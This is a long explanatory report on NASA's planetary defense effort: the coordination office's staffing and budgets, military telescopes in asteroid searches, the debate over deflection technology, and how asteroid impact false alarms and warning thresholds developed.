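Little of the growth went into the office itself, according to the 2025 audit. The PDCO had a budget of $135.5 million in fiscal 2023, but in May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, assisted by a contractor and by part-time staff whose hours added up to about three full-time jobs. At the end of 2024 both the Planetary Defense Officer and the manager of the observations program were serving in an acting capacity. The auditors thought the situation had largely not changed since they criticized it in 2014. Another part of the planetary science division manages NEO Surveyor, which reports its progress to the PDCO.

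The searches continued despite the thin staffing. NASA had found 24 percent of objects 140 meters and larger by September 2014, and that share nearly doubled by April 2025. Most of the people who do this work are at universities, observatories and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the PDCO mainly funds and coordinates them. It also signed agreements with four other federal agencies and developed procedures for warning the government of a possible impact.

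Planning suffered, along with the office's ability to argue for itself inside NASA. The PDCO has never been a formal program under the agency's management rules. That frees a small team from some paperwork, but it leaves the office out of the regular reviews in which programs present their plans, risks and needs to senior managers. Its chief holds a lower rank than the work seems to call for. One official in the planetary science division told the auditors that the division wanted to upgrade the position, but other positions were due to be upgraded first.

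People inside NASA knew about these problems. In July 2023 the agency's policy office drafted a review of how NASA organizes planetary defense, but NASA never released it because officials expected the leadership to object. In March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the office. The PDCO wrote its own proposal in September 2023, asking for a more senior chief, a deputy and more support staff. It presented the proposal to its superiors in March 2024, but they had not acted on it by January 2025.

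NASA's science managers want a detailed long-term plan before they commit funds to missions after NEO Surveyor, but the PDCO says it cannot write a realistic one without knowing roughly how much money to expect. It also has few people to write one. As of May 2025, NASA projected that planetary defense funding would fall sharply after fiscal 2027, with no new spacecraft to follow NEO Surveyor.

About once a decade, the National Academies ask planetary scientists to agree on their priorities, and NASA relies heavily on the resulting survey when it chooses missions. The survey for 2023 to 2032 was the first to include planetary defense, though it came 25 years after NASA started its asteroid program. The auditors regard the inclusion as an important step, and it should make future planetary defense missions easier to justify to other scientists.

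### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24 percent and its science budget by 47 percent. The office spared NEO Surveyor, requesting $266.3 million for it. The proposal would have canceled OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft already in flight that is due to reach Apophis in June 2029, two months after the asteroid passes within 20,000 miles of the Earth. The PDCO does not run or pay for OSIRIS-APEX, although the mission's findings would be useful for planetary defense.

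Congress rejected almost all the cuts in January 2026. The House passed the spending bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and President Trump signed it on January 23, according to *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). NASA's science budget fell by about 1 percent. Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, more than the White House had requested, and provided $20 million to continue OSIRIS-APEX. Kiraly, who directs government relations at the Planetary Society, points to a clause that requires NASA to spend at least the stated amount on each of its science divisions. Members of Congress had reason to want this clause, because the head of the White House budget office had called appropriations a ceiling on spending rather than a floor.

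In April 2026 the White House proposed nearly the same cuts again. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 science missions that the proposal would probably end. The proposal again included funding for NEO Surveyor, which Dreier groups with two other missions that earlier administrations had started and that were close to launch.

The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate subcommittee that funds NASA both criticized the FY2027 budget request as too low at a hearing on April 28, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in *Key Senators Agree NASA FY2027 Budget Request Inadequate* (2026). In May the House Appropriations Committee approved $24.4 billion for NASA instead of the $18.8 billion requested. The committee's bill would still cut science funding by $1.3 billion, but it set aside at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor and $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX,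 according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*.

Congress did not finish the 2027 budget before the fiscal year began. On September 1 it passed a continuing resolution to keep NASA at its 2026 level until December 11 (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). On November 12 the Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA, including $7.43 billion for science, slightly more than in 2026. NASA had also reorganized its directorates and budget accounts during the year (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*), but the subcommittee said the changes came too late to include in the bill. Planetary defense may therefore have to establish its place in a new budget structure just as its largest project ends.

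That project is going well. The manufacturer delivered NEO Surveyor's sunshade ahead of schedule in May 2026, and technicians were inspecting it in Colorado in July, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*. The telescope has been in assembly and testing in Utah. NASA plans to launch it in September 2027, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. That is nine months before the latest date in NASA's 2022 commitment. If the survey then takes 10 to 12 years, NASA will reach the 90 percent goal in the late 2030s, nearly two decades after the deadline.

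The telescope has been safe from the cuts partly because it is nearly finished, and that protection ends at launch. Almost half of the missions on Dreier's list of likely cancellations were spacecraft operating past their original missions. NEO Surveyor's first survey is supposed to last five years, and its work to bring the catalog from two-thirds complete to 90 percent would probably come after that, when missions are more vulnerable to cancellation. The PDCO would then have to defend the telescope's operating budget every year, and in May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant to do it.

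## Military telescopes and satellites in the search for asteroids

In 1998 NASA set out to find most of the large near-Earth asteroids. It had about $3 million a year for the search and no money for new telescopes. The US Air Force already had suitable telescopes because it had spent decades cataloging satellites and space debris. It supported asteroid research, as the armed forces had supported early climate science, but kept priority in using its equipment.

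### Why satellite trackers can find asteroids

Through a telescope, a distant satellite and an asteroid both look like faint points of light moving against the stars. To find either, an observer has to search a large area of sky quickly. That takes a telescope with a wide field of view, a sensitive detector, and software that picks out moving points.

In the mid-1990s, detectors were the main limit on asteroid searches. Astronomers were replacing film with charge-coupled devices (CCDs), the light-sensitive chips in digital cameras. Stokes, Shelly and colleagues explain in *The Lincoln Near-Earth Asteroid Research (LINEAR) Program* (1998) that many commercial chips registered at most 30 percent of the light because it had to pass through the wiring first. Large chips could also take tens of seconds to read out. If each exposure lasts 10 seconds and the readout takes 30, the telescope collects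 light only a quarter of the time.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US military, had designed a better chip for tracking satellites. Light entered the chip from the back, which raised the share of light it detected to 65 percent. The chip moved each finished image into a storage area within milliseconds, so the next exposure could start immediately.

The laboratory's software compared up to five images of the same patch of sky, taken about half an hour apart. It lined them up on the stars, removed the background and kept only the bright spots. Then it paired each spot in the first image with every spot in the last one that an asteroid could have reached between the two exposures. Each pair implied a speed and a direction, so the program checked whether the images in between showed a spot in the right place, and discarded pairs with too few matches. Near-Earth objects usually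 cross the sky faster than the ordinary asteroids between Mars and Jupiter, so the fastest of the remaining spots were the best candidates for near-Earth objects.

### What NEAT and LINEAR found

In December 1995 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory put its own camera on an Air Force telescope on Maui, Hawaii, and began the Near-Earth Asteroid Tracking program (NEAT). Air Force contractors operated the telescope. A team using film might find 20 to 50 asteroids a month, according to Nextgov's *NEAT system tracks Earth-threatening asteroids* (1996), while NEAT spotted more than 2,400 objects in its first months. Few of them came near the Earth, and over its first two and a half years NEAT discovered about one near-Earth object a month.

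Lincoln Laboratory's own survey, LINEAR, did much better. It used the new chip on a one-meter telescope at a test site in New Mexico, and in spring 1998 it was finding about 12 near-Earth objects a month. Stokes, Evans and colleagues (2000) report in *Lincoln Near-Earth Asteroid Program (LINEAR)* that astronomers worldwide discovered 338 near-Earth asteroids between March 1998 and September 1999, and that LINEAR found 239 of them, or 71 percent. It also found 69 of the 100 that were larger than 1 km. LINEAR remained the leading survey until the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona overtook it in 2005, and it did much to help NASA reach the 1 km goal.

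The asteroid search could move this fast on little money because the Air Force had already funded the expensive parts (the chip, the telescope design and the test site) to track satellites. The search had to cover only the extra cost of using them. Stokes and colleagues estimated that two or three one-meter telescopes with the new chips could finish in ten years the kind of survey that NASA's 1992 workshop had planned to do in 25 years with six much larger telescopes. They were describing their own system, and NASA needed several other surveys and about 12 years. Grant Stokes also headed the 2003 NASA study that found LINEAR such good value for money, so that finding should be treated with some caution.

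In March 1998 LINEAR detected 22 possible near-Earth objects, but astronomers confirmed only 13. Stokes and colleagues thought LINEAR's new speed had overloaded the observers who did the follow-up work, many of them amateurs. The team spent more of its own telescope time on follow-up in April and May and lost no objects in those months.

### The owner's priorities

In 1996 NEAT had 12 nights a month on an Air Force telescope. In January 1997 the Air Force needed the telescope more, and NASA's share fell to six nights. In 2000 the program moved to another Air Force telescope on Maui that was available on more nights, and in 2001 it added a civilian telescope at Palomar Observatory in California. The program ended in 2007.

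In 2014, LINEAR moved to the far more powerful 3.5-meter Space Surveillance Telescope. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had paid for the telescope to track satellites and debris in high orbits. According to Landis and colleagues, the asteroid search got four to six nights a month in the first year and about eight in the second. The Catalina survey, whose telescopes are dedicated to finding asteroids, observes on 24 nights in each lunar month. In October 2016, DARPA handed the Space Surveillance Telescope to the Air Force, which had it shipped to Western Australia. It did not operate again until 2022.

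Borrowing military telescopes seems to have worked best when the asteroid search was also useful to the military. LINEAR ran at an experimental site, where looking for asteroids was a good test of detectors that the Air Force was about to install in its tracking stations. NEAT used a telescope from the working network, which meant the telescope couldn't track satellites on nights when it was searching for asteroids.

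### Fireballs and secrecy

The armed forces also had data that astronomers could not have collected themselves. US satellites that watch for the heat of missile launches and the flashes of nuclear explosions also detect fireballs, the flashes of small asteroids breaking up in the atmosphere. The sensors record when and where a fireball occurred and how its brightness changed. Scientists add up the light to get the radiated energy, then use the typical ratio of radiated to total energy to estimate the impact energy. If they also know the speed, they can work out the mass. For example, an impact of 5 kilotons at 20 km per second implies an object of about 100 tonnes, which would be about 4 meters across if made of ordinary rock.

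Because the satellites cover most of the globe, counting fireballs gives the impact rate for small objects without having to guess how many asteroids remain undiscovered. In 2002, Peter Brown and colleagues published in *Nature* a count of about 300 fireballs over eight and a half years. They estimated that a 5-kiloton impact happens about once a year, and that an explosion like the one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908 happens about once in 1,000 years. The Tunguska estimate is less certain because none of the fireballs they counted was nearly that large.

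Around 2009 the military stopped releasing this information, apparently to avoid revealing what its satellites could detect. In 2013 the Air Force and NASA agreed on a way to publish it again, and NASA began listing fireballs on a public website. The Space Force, which had taken over the satellites, released a much larger set of brightness records in 2022. The satellites kept recording throughout, so the restriction delayed research but left no permanent gap in the data. The public list still gives speeds for many fireballs without margins of error, so outside scientists cannot fully check the numbers.

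Secrecy could be dangerous as well as inconvenient. A 1993 workshop in Erice, Sicily, warned that someone could mistake a small object exploding in the atmosphere for something else, presumably a nuclear attack, and considered this a significant near-term threat (Ettore Majorana Centre, *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth*, 1993). Sharing the data quickly is one way to reduce that risk.

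### The 1992 workshop at Los Alamos

Congress ordered two workshops in 1990. The second, on stopping an asteroid, met at Los Alamos National Laboratory in January 1992. The NASA official in charge invited many former colleagues from the nuclear weapons laboratories and, at the last minute, a few astronomers. Discover magazine later called the meeting a "rare commingling" of the two groups. According to the *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop*, participants discussed how to inspect, land on, irradiate, deflect or destroy an approaching object. Johndale Solem of Los Alamos, for instance, analyzed both projectiles and nuclear explosives in *Interception of Comets and Asteroids on Collision Course with Earth*.

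The meeting went badly. Time's *Look Out* reported the suspicion that the weapons scientists were using asteroids as "an excuse for revitalizing their jobs". The Soviet Union had dissolved a few weeks earlier, and the laboratories did need a new mission. Later proposals did not ease the suspicion. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Edward Teller, who had led the push for the American hydrogen bomb, urged his colleagues at a 1995 meeting to consider putting large new nuclear weapons into orbit to protect the planet. The planetary scientist H. Jay Melosh, who was there, found the American and Russian weapons designers' enthusiasm bizarre.

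The timing only partly supports the suspicion. A scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory had written about deflecting asteroids in 1984, well before the Cold War ended. Scientists outside the weapons laboratories also agreed that nuclear explosions seemed to be the only practical way at the time to deflect objects much larger than 100 meters.

Outsiders could check the calculations, whatever the motives behind them. In *Cosmic Bombardment II* (1990), a report that featured at the workshop, Wood, Hyde and Ishikawa proposed a non-nuclear shield against asteroids as small as 4 meters. They spread the value of the world's people and property evenly over the Earth's surface, which gave about $2 million per square kilometer. They calculated that an asteroid 10 meters across would strike every ten years on average, devastating 32 square kilometers and doing $64 million of damage. Adding up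 the expected damage from asteroids of all sizes, they valued a shield at about $60 million a year.

Wood and colleagues were about right on how often the smallest objects arrive. They expected a 4-meter asteroid roughly once a year, which agrees well with later satellite data. But they greatly overestimated the damage. On their assumptions, the 18-meter object that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 should have destroyed almost everything within 5 or 6 km, but it broke a great many windows and killed nobody. In *What Can We Do About It?*, Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos nevertheless estimated that spending $50 million to $100 million a year on detection and defense was justified. NASA was then spending at most $1.5 million a year on searches.

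### Could someone aim an asteroid at the Earth?

The best-known objection to the Los Alamos plans came from Carl Sagan, the astronomer and popular writer, and Steven Ostro of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They complained that in three days no one at the workshop had clearly said that deflection technology might itself be dangerous. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), they supported the search for asteroids but wanted to put off building any means of deflecting them.

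They began by observing that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one toward it. They conceded that aiming at the Earth is harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Among the 100 or so large Earth-crossing asteroids then known, about one a century would pass close enough to be redirected at the Earth. The best candidate, 1991 OA, could be redirected in 2070 with nuclear explosions totaling about 60 megatons. If astronomers cataloged all 2,000 thought to exist, there would be a candidate every five years at the same rate.

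Sagan and Ostro thought misuse of asteroid-deflection technology was probably much more likely than a catastrophic natural impact, since the twentieth century had already produced Hitler and Stalin. They put the chance of such an impact in the next century at one in a few thousand. A survey would probably give decades of warning, so waiting to build a deflection system would add almost no risk.

A successful survey strengthens the case for waiting. In the earlier example, finding 90 percent of the large asteroids cut the estimated chance of an impact this century from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. A deflection system kept ready for such asteroids could then remove at most that remaining risk. If the chance of somebody using the system to cause an equally large impact were more than 1 in 50,000 per century, the world would be safer without it. Nobody knows how to measure a chance that small,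 and the dispute depends largely on guesses about it.

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two replies: aiming an asteroid at the Earth is much harder than deflecting one, and people who want to do harm have easier weapons. A rough calculation supports the first. If an asteroid is heading for the center of the Earth, engineers must shift its arrival point by about 6,400 km, in any direction, to make it miss. If it would have passed at the Moon's distance, an attacker must shift it about 60 times as far, and in the right direction, to make it hit. With ten years to act, and ignoring the complications of real orbits, the defender needs a speed change of about 2 cm per second and the attacker about 1.2 meters per second. Sagan and Ostro themselves thought that a single push of more than about 1 meter per second would break the asteroid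 apart. An attacker could wait for an asteroid that passes closer, but those are rarer.

The second reply is more convincing for governments than for fanatics. A state that can send nuclear explosives to an asteroid can send them to another country in under an hour, so it has little reason to use an asteroid as a weapon. Sagan and Ostro also worried about someone who wanted to kill indiscriminately, since an asteroid could kill far more people than a few bombs. But that person would have to control a space program for years, and other countries might be watching the asteroid during that time.

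The case for waiting is weakest when there would be little warning. Comets from the outer solar system may give only a few months' notice, and Sagan and Ostro accepted that the world would have no defense against them for the time being. They also said little about stopping smaller asteroids, which hit more often and which astronomers may find only a few years before impact. The case for waiting is therefore stronger against keeping a nuclear system ready than against testing a method that can move only small objects.

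NASA tested asteroid deflection with DART in 2022, although nobody had found a dangerous asteroid on course to hit Earth. Deudney (2023) treats the mission as the debut of a major new technology. Sagan and Ostro had doubted that international controls could ever be reliable enough, but Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, still see a need for ready-to-use international agreements.

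### Felicity Mellor's critique

In *Colliding Worlds*, Felicity Mellor (2007), who studies science communication at Imperial College London, argued that astronomers had promoted asteroids as a threat by telling stories in which technology saves the world. Such stories need a weapon at the end. In her view, this drew astronomers toward the scientists of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defense program, and helped make weapons in space seem legitimate.

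*Preparing for Planetary Defense* (Johnson, 1995) recounts that after a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, the House science committee told NASA to coordinate with the Defense Department in planning its asteroid survey. Lindley Johnson, who later became NASA's Planetary Defense Officer, was an Air Force officer at the time.

Mellor's account fits less well with what the government later bought. The government paid for searches, and later for a spacecraft that carried no explosives, but it never built the nuclear defense that the laboratories wanted and several planetary scientists publicly opposed. Mellor could answer that a story can make space weapons more acceptable even if nobody builds one to stop asteroids, which is true but hard to test. In any case, the astronomers had a practical reason to work with the military, since it owned the best search equipment and NASA could not afford its own.

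## Asteroid false alarms and the rules for announcing a threat

In March 1998, the world's clearing house for asteroid data announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 30 years, then withdrew the warning about a day later. At the time, LINEAR was starting to find near-Earth asteroids faster than observers could follow them up. Astronomers spent much of the next two decades working out how to handle such warnings better.

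### The 1997 XF11 alarm

Jim Scotti of the Spacewatch survey in Arizona had discovered the asteroid, 1997 XF11, the previous December. It was 1 to 2 km across, about the size at which an impact could threaten civilization. Observers sent its positions to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which collects asteroid data for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). According to the center's press sheet, which Internet Scout archived, two months of observations suggested that the asteroid would miss Earth by about 800,000 km in October 2028. New observations from early March reduced the estimate to about 48,000 km.

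Brian Marsden, the center's director, published the result on March 11 in a circular to astronomers, without asking anyone at another institution to check it. He wrote that the asteroid was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon. In a note for the press, he added that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question", and the American Astronomical Society quickly emailed the note to science journalists. Marsden gave no probability of an impact, but other astronomers worked out from his figures that it must be at least 1 in 1,000, according to Chapman's *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1999).

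Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) asked Marsden for the March observations and got them about two hours later. Within 15 minutes they had calculated that the chance of an impact in 2028 was effectively zero. On March 12 their colleagues Eleanor Helin and Ken Lawrence found the asteroid on photographs from 1990. With eight years of positions instead of three months, both JPL and Marsden calculated that it would miss by about 960,000 km, and Marsden withdrew the warning.

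Marsden called the episode "science working at its best" in his own account, *1997 XF11* (1999). Other astronomers had ignored the asteroid, so he asked for old images and published its predicted positions for 1990. Colleagues found it within a day. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who took part in the argument, thought the old images were unnecessary because Marsden's existing observations were enough to rule out an impact. Ten specialists, including Chapman, Yeomans and Chodas, took the same view in NASA's *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth* (1998). They added that the center had never calculated an impact probability, so its talk of a small chance was largely subjective.

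The geometry supports the critics. After three months of observations, astronomers knew the asteroid's orbit quite well but not how far along it the asteroid would be in 2028. Its possible positions formed a strip more than 1,000 times as long as it was wide. The strip came no closer to the Earth's center than about 25,000 to 30,000 km, and the Earth's radius is 6,400 km, so the asteroid would miss wherever it was on the strip. The 1990 images greatly shortened the strip, which changed the predicted miss distance a great deal but hardly affected the chance of a collision.

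Marsden had a better argument about later years. A close pass in 2028 would have changed the asteroid's orbit, and if the asteroid had passed through one of a few tiny parts of the strip, called keyholes, it would have hit the Earth in 2037 or 2040. He estimated the chance at up to 1 in 100,000, and Chodas roughly agreed. But this was not a reason to hurry, because Marsden worked it out after the announcement, and the chance of an undiscovered asteroid of that size hitting the Earth in any single year is about the same.

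Accounts differ on why the correction took so long. Chapman reports that two colleagues asked Marsden on the first evening to publish the JPL result and that he refused. Marsden's associate Daniel Green told the Washington Post that the staff were busy with television interviews the next day and that Marsden heard about JPL's conclusion from reporters (Sawyer, *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*). Neither is a neutral witness, since Chapman was one of Marsden's critics and Green worked for Marsden.

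Marsden should have asked for a check, and his policy of holding new observations for a month made it hard for anyone else to provide one. But Chapman (1998) points out in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* that the data available by late December already ruled out a 2028 impact. Nobody did the calculation for more than two months. The experts at JPL had no funding for it, and NASA officials wrongly assumed that Marsden was good at such calculations. NASA was paying people to find asteroids but had not made anyone responsible for working out whether they were dangerous. It soon opened a near-Earth object office at JPL, with Yeomans in charge.

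### Why the chance of impact rises before it falls

In many later alarms the strip of possible positions did cross the Earth, so an impact was possible. Suppose the strip is 1,300,000 km long and the Earth, which is 12,742 km wide, lies inside it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 12,742 divided by 1,300,000, or about 1 percent.

New observations then shorten the strip to 400,000 km. The Earth is still inside it and takes up a larger share, so the chance rises to about 3.2 percent. After more observations the strip no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to zero, although the asteroid's course has not changed.

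A rise in the estimated chance of impact is not a sign that it will keep rising. When the estimate was 1 percent, there was about a 31 percent chance that the Earth would still be inside the strip of possible positions after new observations shortened it, which would raise the estimate to 3.2 percent. There was a 69 percent chance that the Earth would be outside the strip, which would reduce the estimate to about zero. The first estimate was correct on average, since 31 percent of 3.2 percent is 1 percent. About 31 in 32 asteroids that reach 3.2 percent will still miss.

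In practice, each night's observations shorten the strip a little. Most of the time the Earth stays inside it and the chance of impact rises slightly, so people following the news may see several increases before the all-clear. The asteroid is also more likely to be near the middle of the strip than near the ends, so the chance usually falls over several days as the Earth ends up nearer one end, rather than dropping to zero at once.

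### The Torino and Palermo scales

Richard Binzel of MIT wanted to give the public a single number for how seriously to take a prediction. He had proposed a five-point scale in 1997, and using Marsden's figures, he rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5, higher than he had expected any asteroid to score. In June 1999, a workshop in Turin endorsed a revised version, which became the Torino scale.

The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. An object at 0 needs no attention, and levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen. An asteroid 1 km across moves from 0 to 1 when its chance of impact reaches about one in a million. Level 3 means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that would cause local destruction. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, Binzel recommended always giving the number together with the date of the encounter.

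Binzel said that the scale's warnings of very unlikely impacts had frightened the public, "the opposite of what was intended", according to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*. In 2005 astronomers changed the description of levels 2 to 4 from events "meriting concern" to events "meriting attention by astronomers". The new wording is more accurate, because at those levels the most useful response is nearly always to observe the asteroid again.

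Specialists needed a finer measure to decide which asteroids to observe first. Steven Chesley and colleagues, among them Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans (2002), proposed what became the Palermo scale. It compares a predicted impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that some other object with at least as much energy hits the Earth before the same date:

PS = log10(p / (fB × T)), where fB = 0.03 × E^(-0.8)

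Here p is the chance of the predicted impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons of TNT. The background rate, fB, is the expected number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A score of 0 means the prediction is as worrying as the background risk, a score of 1 means it is ten times as worrying, and a score of -2 means it is a hundredth as worrying.

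For an 8-megaton object with a 3.1 percent chance of hitting in eight years, the formula gives a background rate of about 0.0057 impacts a year, or one every 176 years. That comes to about 0.045 expected impacts over eight years. Dividing 0.031 by 0.045 gives about 0.68, and its logarithm is about -0.17. The asteroid would therefore be slightly less of a danger over those eight years than all the other objects that could do as much damage combined.

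This result depends heavily on the background rate, which is uncertain for objects of this size. Peter Brown's count of fireballs suggested that an explosion like the one at Tunguska, which had roughly similar energy, happens only about once in 1,000 years. At that rate the same asteroid would score about 0.6, or four times the background. Palermo scores are useful for ranking asteroids, but a score near zero is weak evidence of whether a small asteroid's risk is above or below the background.

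### Checking a prediction without hiding it

In 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa tried to set a better example than the XF11 announcement. He and his colleagues had found that another large asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth several decades later. He sent their paper to other experts, gave them two weeks to object, and then put it on his website without publicity. The moderator of an internet newsletter found it and accused him of a cover-up, and newspapers around the world reported the story.

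The IAU chose confidential review anyway. Under its *Position Statement* (2001), anyone who predicted an impact with a Palermo score of 0 or more could send the calculations to a small committee, which would normally reply within 72 hours. The procedure was voluntary, and the scientists could still publish.

Computers soon made the committee largely unnecessary. JPL and Pisa each built a system that calculated the chance of impact for newly discovered asteroids and put the results online. According to *Working Group on Near Earth Objects*, review had become "automatic and practically instantaneous". In remarks printed with *IAU Role*, Alan Harris, an asteroid researcher involved in both the XF11 and AN10 discussions, later said that the committee had "backfired". Two independent, public calculations provide most of what a confidential committee could, and they leave less room for accusations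 of secrecy.

### The alarms of 2004

On January 13, 2004, LINEAR sent the Minor Planet Center four observations of a faint object, all made within an hour. The center's software fitted an orbit to them and posted predicted positions so other observers could look for the object. Nobody at the center noticed that on this orbit the object, later named 2004 AS1, would hit the Earth in about a day.

Reiner Stoss, a European amateur astronomer, pointed out in an online chat group that the object should become 40 times brighter by the next day. Harris read the message and alerted JPL, where one expert calculated a roughly one-in-four chance of impact. The object seemed to be about 30 meters across, large enough that it might injure people on the ground. President Bush was due to give a speech at NASA headquarters the next day.

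The observations were still private, because the center did not release data from a single night. It gave them to JPL after about an hour and 45 minutes. Experts in Arizona and Italy complained that they never got them. Marsden replaced the posted orbit with a harmless one that fitted the same observations, and a colleague then replaced that with one that predicted a near miss, though neither had any new data.

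Cloud covered many of the observatories that could have helped. Brian Warner, an amateur astronomer in Colorado with a 20-inch telescope, settled the question by searching the patch of sky where the object would be if it were going to hit. Milani's group had worked out this method in 1999 for a lost asteroid. Warner found nothing, which ruled out an impact. The object turned out to be millions of miles away.

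*NEO News (02/19/04) Short warning times (and how to deal with them)* (Morrison, 2004) reports that the IAU's working group on near-Earth objects said nobody had made a significant error and congratulated those involved. Chapman blamed astronomers for not having planned for such a case. Both views are reasonable, but a system that relied on an amateur having clear skies was fragile. A 72-hour review would also have been too slow for an impact expected within 36 hours. The working group proposed two interim rules: experts should receive the raw data immediately, and astronomers should search for the object on its collision course before trying to find its true orbit.

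Apophis caused a longer alarm that December. The estimated chance of an impact in April 2029 rose to about 2.7 percent, and Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest rating any asteroid has had. The estimate peaked on December 27, the day after the Indian Ocean tsunami, so the modest press coverage is a poor guide to how the media would react in an ordinary week. Images from the previous March then showed that Apophis would miss in 2029. A small chance remained that it would pass through a keyhole and hit in 2036, which astronomers did not rule out until 2013, according to a history of past alarms hosted by the European Space Agency.

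### Thresholds for a warning

The United Nations committee on outer space had been discussing impacts since 1999, and in 2014 its work led to two new bodies, according to *IAU and Hazardous Near Earth Objects*. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together the groups that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that might have to deflect one. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) states when each should act:

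| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | any |
| Governments begin planning on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1 percent threshold as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late, and as a number that people can understand. It set the size threshold for planning on the ground at 20 meters because the 18-meter object over Chelyabinsk had done surprising damage. A space mission takes longer to prepare than an evacuation, so mission planning starts earlier and at a lower probability of impact.

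These thresholds settle in advance a question that Marsden had to answer alone in an afternoon. Under them, 1997 XF11 would not have led to a warning, because experts would have had to verify the calculation first, and the verified chance of impact was effectively zero.

### The test of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. Within a week, astronomers had identified a possible impact on December 22, 2032, according to *2024 YR4* (2026). The asteroid was between 40 and 100 meters across. When its chance of hitting the Earth passed 1 percent, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first formal warning, on January 29, 2025. The asteroid also qualified for the attention of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group if it was larger than 50 meters, but its chance of impact never came near the 10 percent threshold for planning on the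 ground.

NASA and ESA both gave the roughly 99 percent chance of a miss alongside the 1 percent chance of an impact, and explained that the figure would change with more observations. The chance of an impact then rose, as in the example above. By the time of the warning, the asteroid had become so faint that only large telescopes could usefully measure its position. Several of them followed it through the peak of about 3 percent in February, and observations in the second half of that month ruled out an impact, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). At the peak, 2024 YR4 was at level 3 on the Torino scale.

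The warning procedure worked, but the timing was lucky. The asteroid was moving away and faded from view that spring. If it had faded while the Earth was still inside the strip, ordinary follow-up could not have resumed until 2028, which according to *2024 YR4* would be too late to prepare a deflection mission. Astronomers were already searching archives for earlier images in case this happened.

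The Moon was still inside the strip of the asteroid's possible positions, with a 4.3 percent chance of an impact on the same day in 2032. Earth was safe, but a lunar impact might have endangered satellites and astronauts. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again, when it was far too faint for telescopes on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, by Narrett, Pravec and Thomas, reports that the new positions reduced the uncertainty by a factor of more than 30 and put the closest approach at 22,900 km from the Moon's center, give or take 800 km. NASA announced in March that the asteroid would not hit the Moon, and explained that astronomers now knew the orbit more precisely and that the orbit itself had not shifted. More precise knowledge of the orbit had also caused the earlier rise in the impact probability.

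### Do false alarms reduce trust?

Chapman thought astronomers had "lost some credibility" over 1997 XF11. He could point to headlines such as the New York Post's "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!", but he had no measurements, and he also described most of the coverage as benign. Binzel's remark that warnings frightened people is also an expert's impression, and it isn't evidence of lost credibility, because people frightened by one warning may still believe the next.

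The 1998 alarm did not cause the field to lose its funding. Afterwards, asteroid impacts became the second most common subject of letters to NASA's administrator, behind the "Face on Mars", and two months after the alarm NASA committed to the 1 km goal. Chapman thinks the alarm changed NASA's attitude, although Congress was already pressing the agency. Some observers argued that Marsden deserved praise because the publicity might bring in money. That argument is uncomfortable for a field that depends on being believed, because it gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious of the next alarm.

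The strong support for asteroid monitoring in the 2023 Pew survey suggests that 25 years of false alarms had not turned the public against the work. But Pew asked about priorities, and people can want NASA to watch for asteroids without believing a particular warning. A survey that measured the same people's trust in astronomers before and after an alarm would be better evidence. Without one, there is little evidence either way on whether false alarms damage trust.

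The alarms so far have also done little harm, because the public had to do almost nothing in response. Nobody evacuated a city over 1997 XF11 or 2024 YR4. An asteroid that reaches the 10 percent threshold would be a harder test, since governments would start planning for an impact on particular places. If the probability estimates are right, up to nine out of ten such warnings will end in a miss.

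## Cold War money for early climate science

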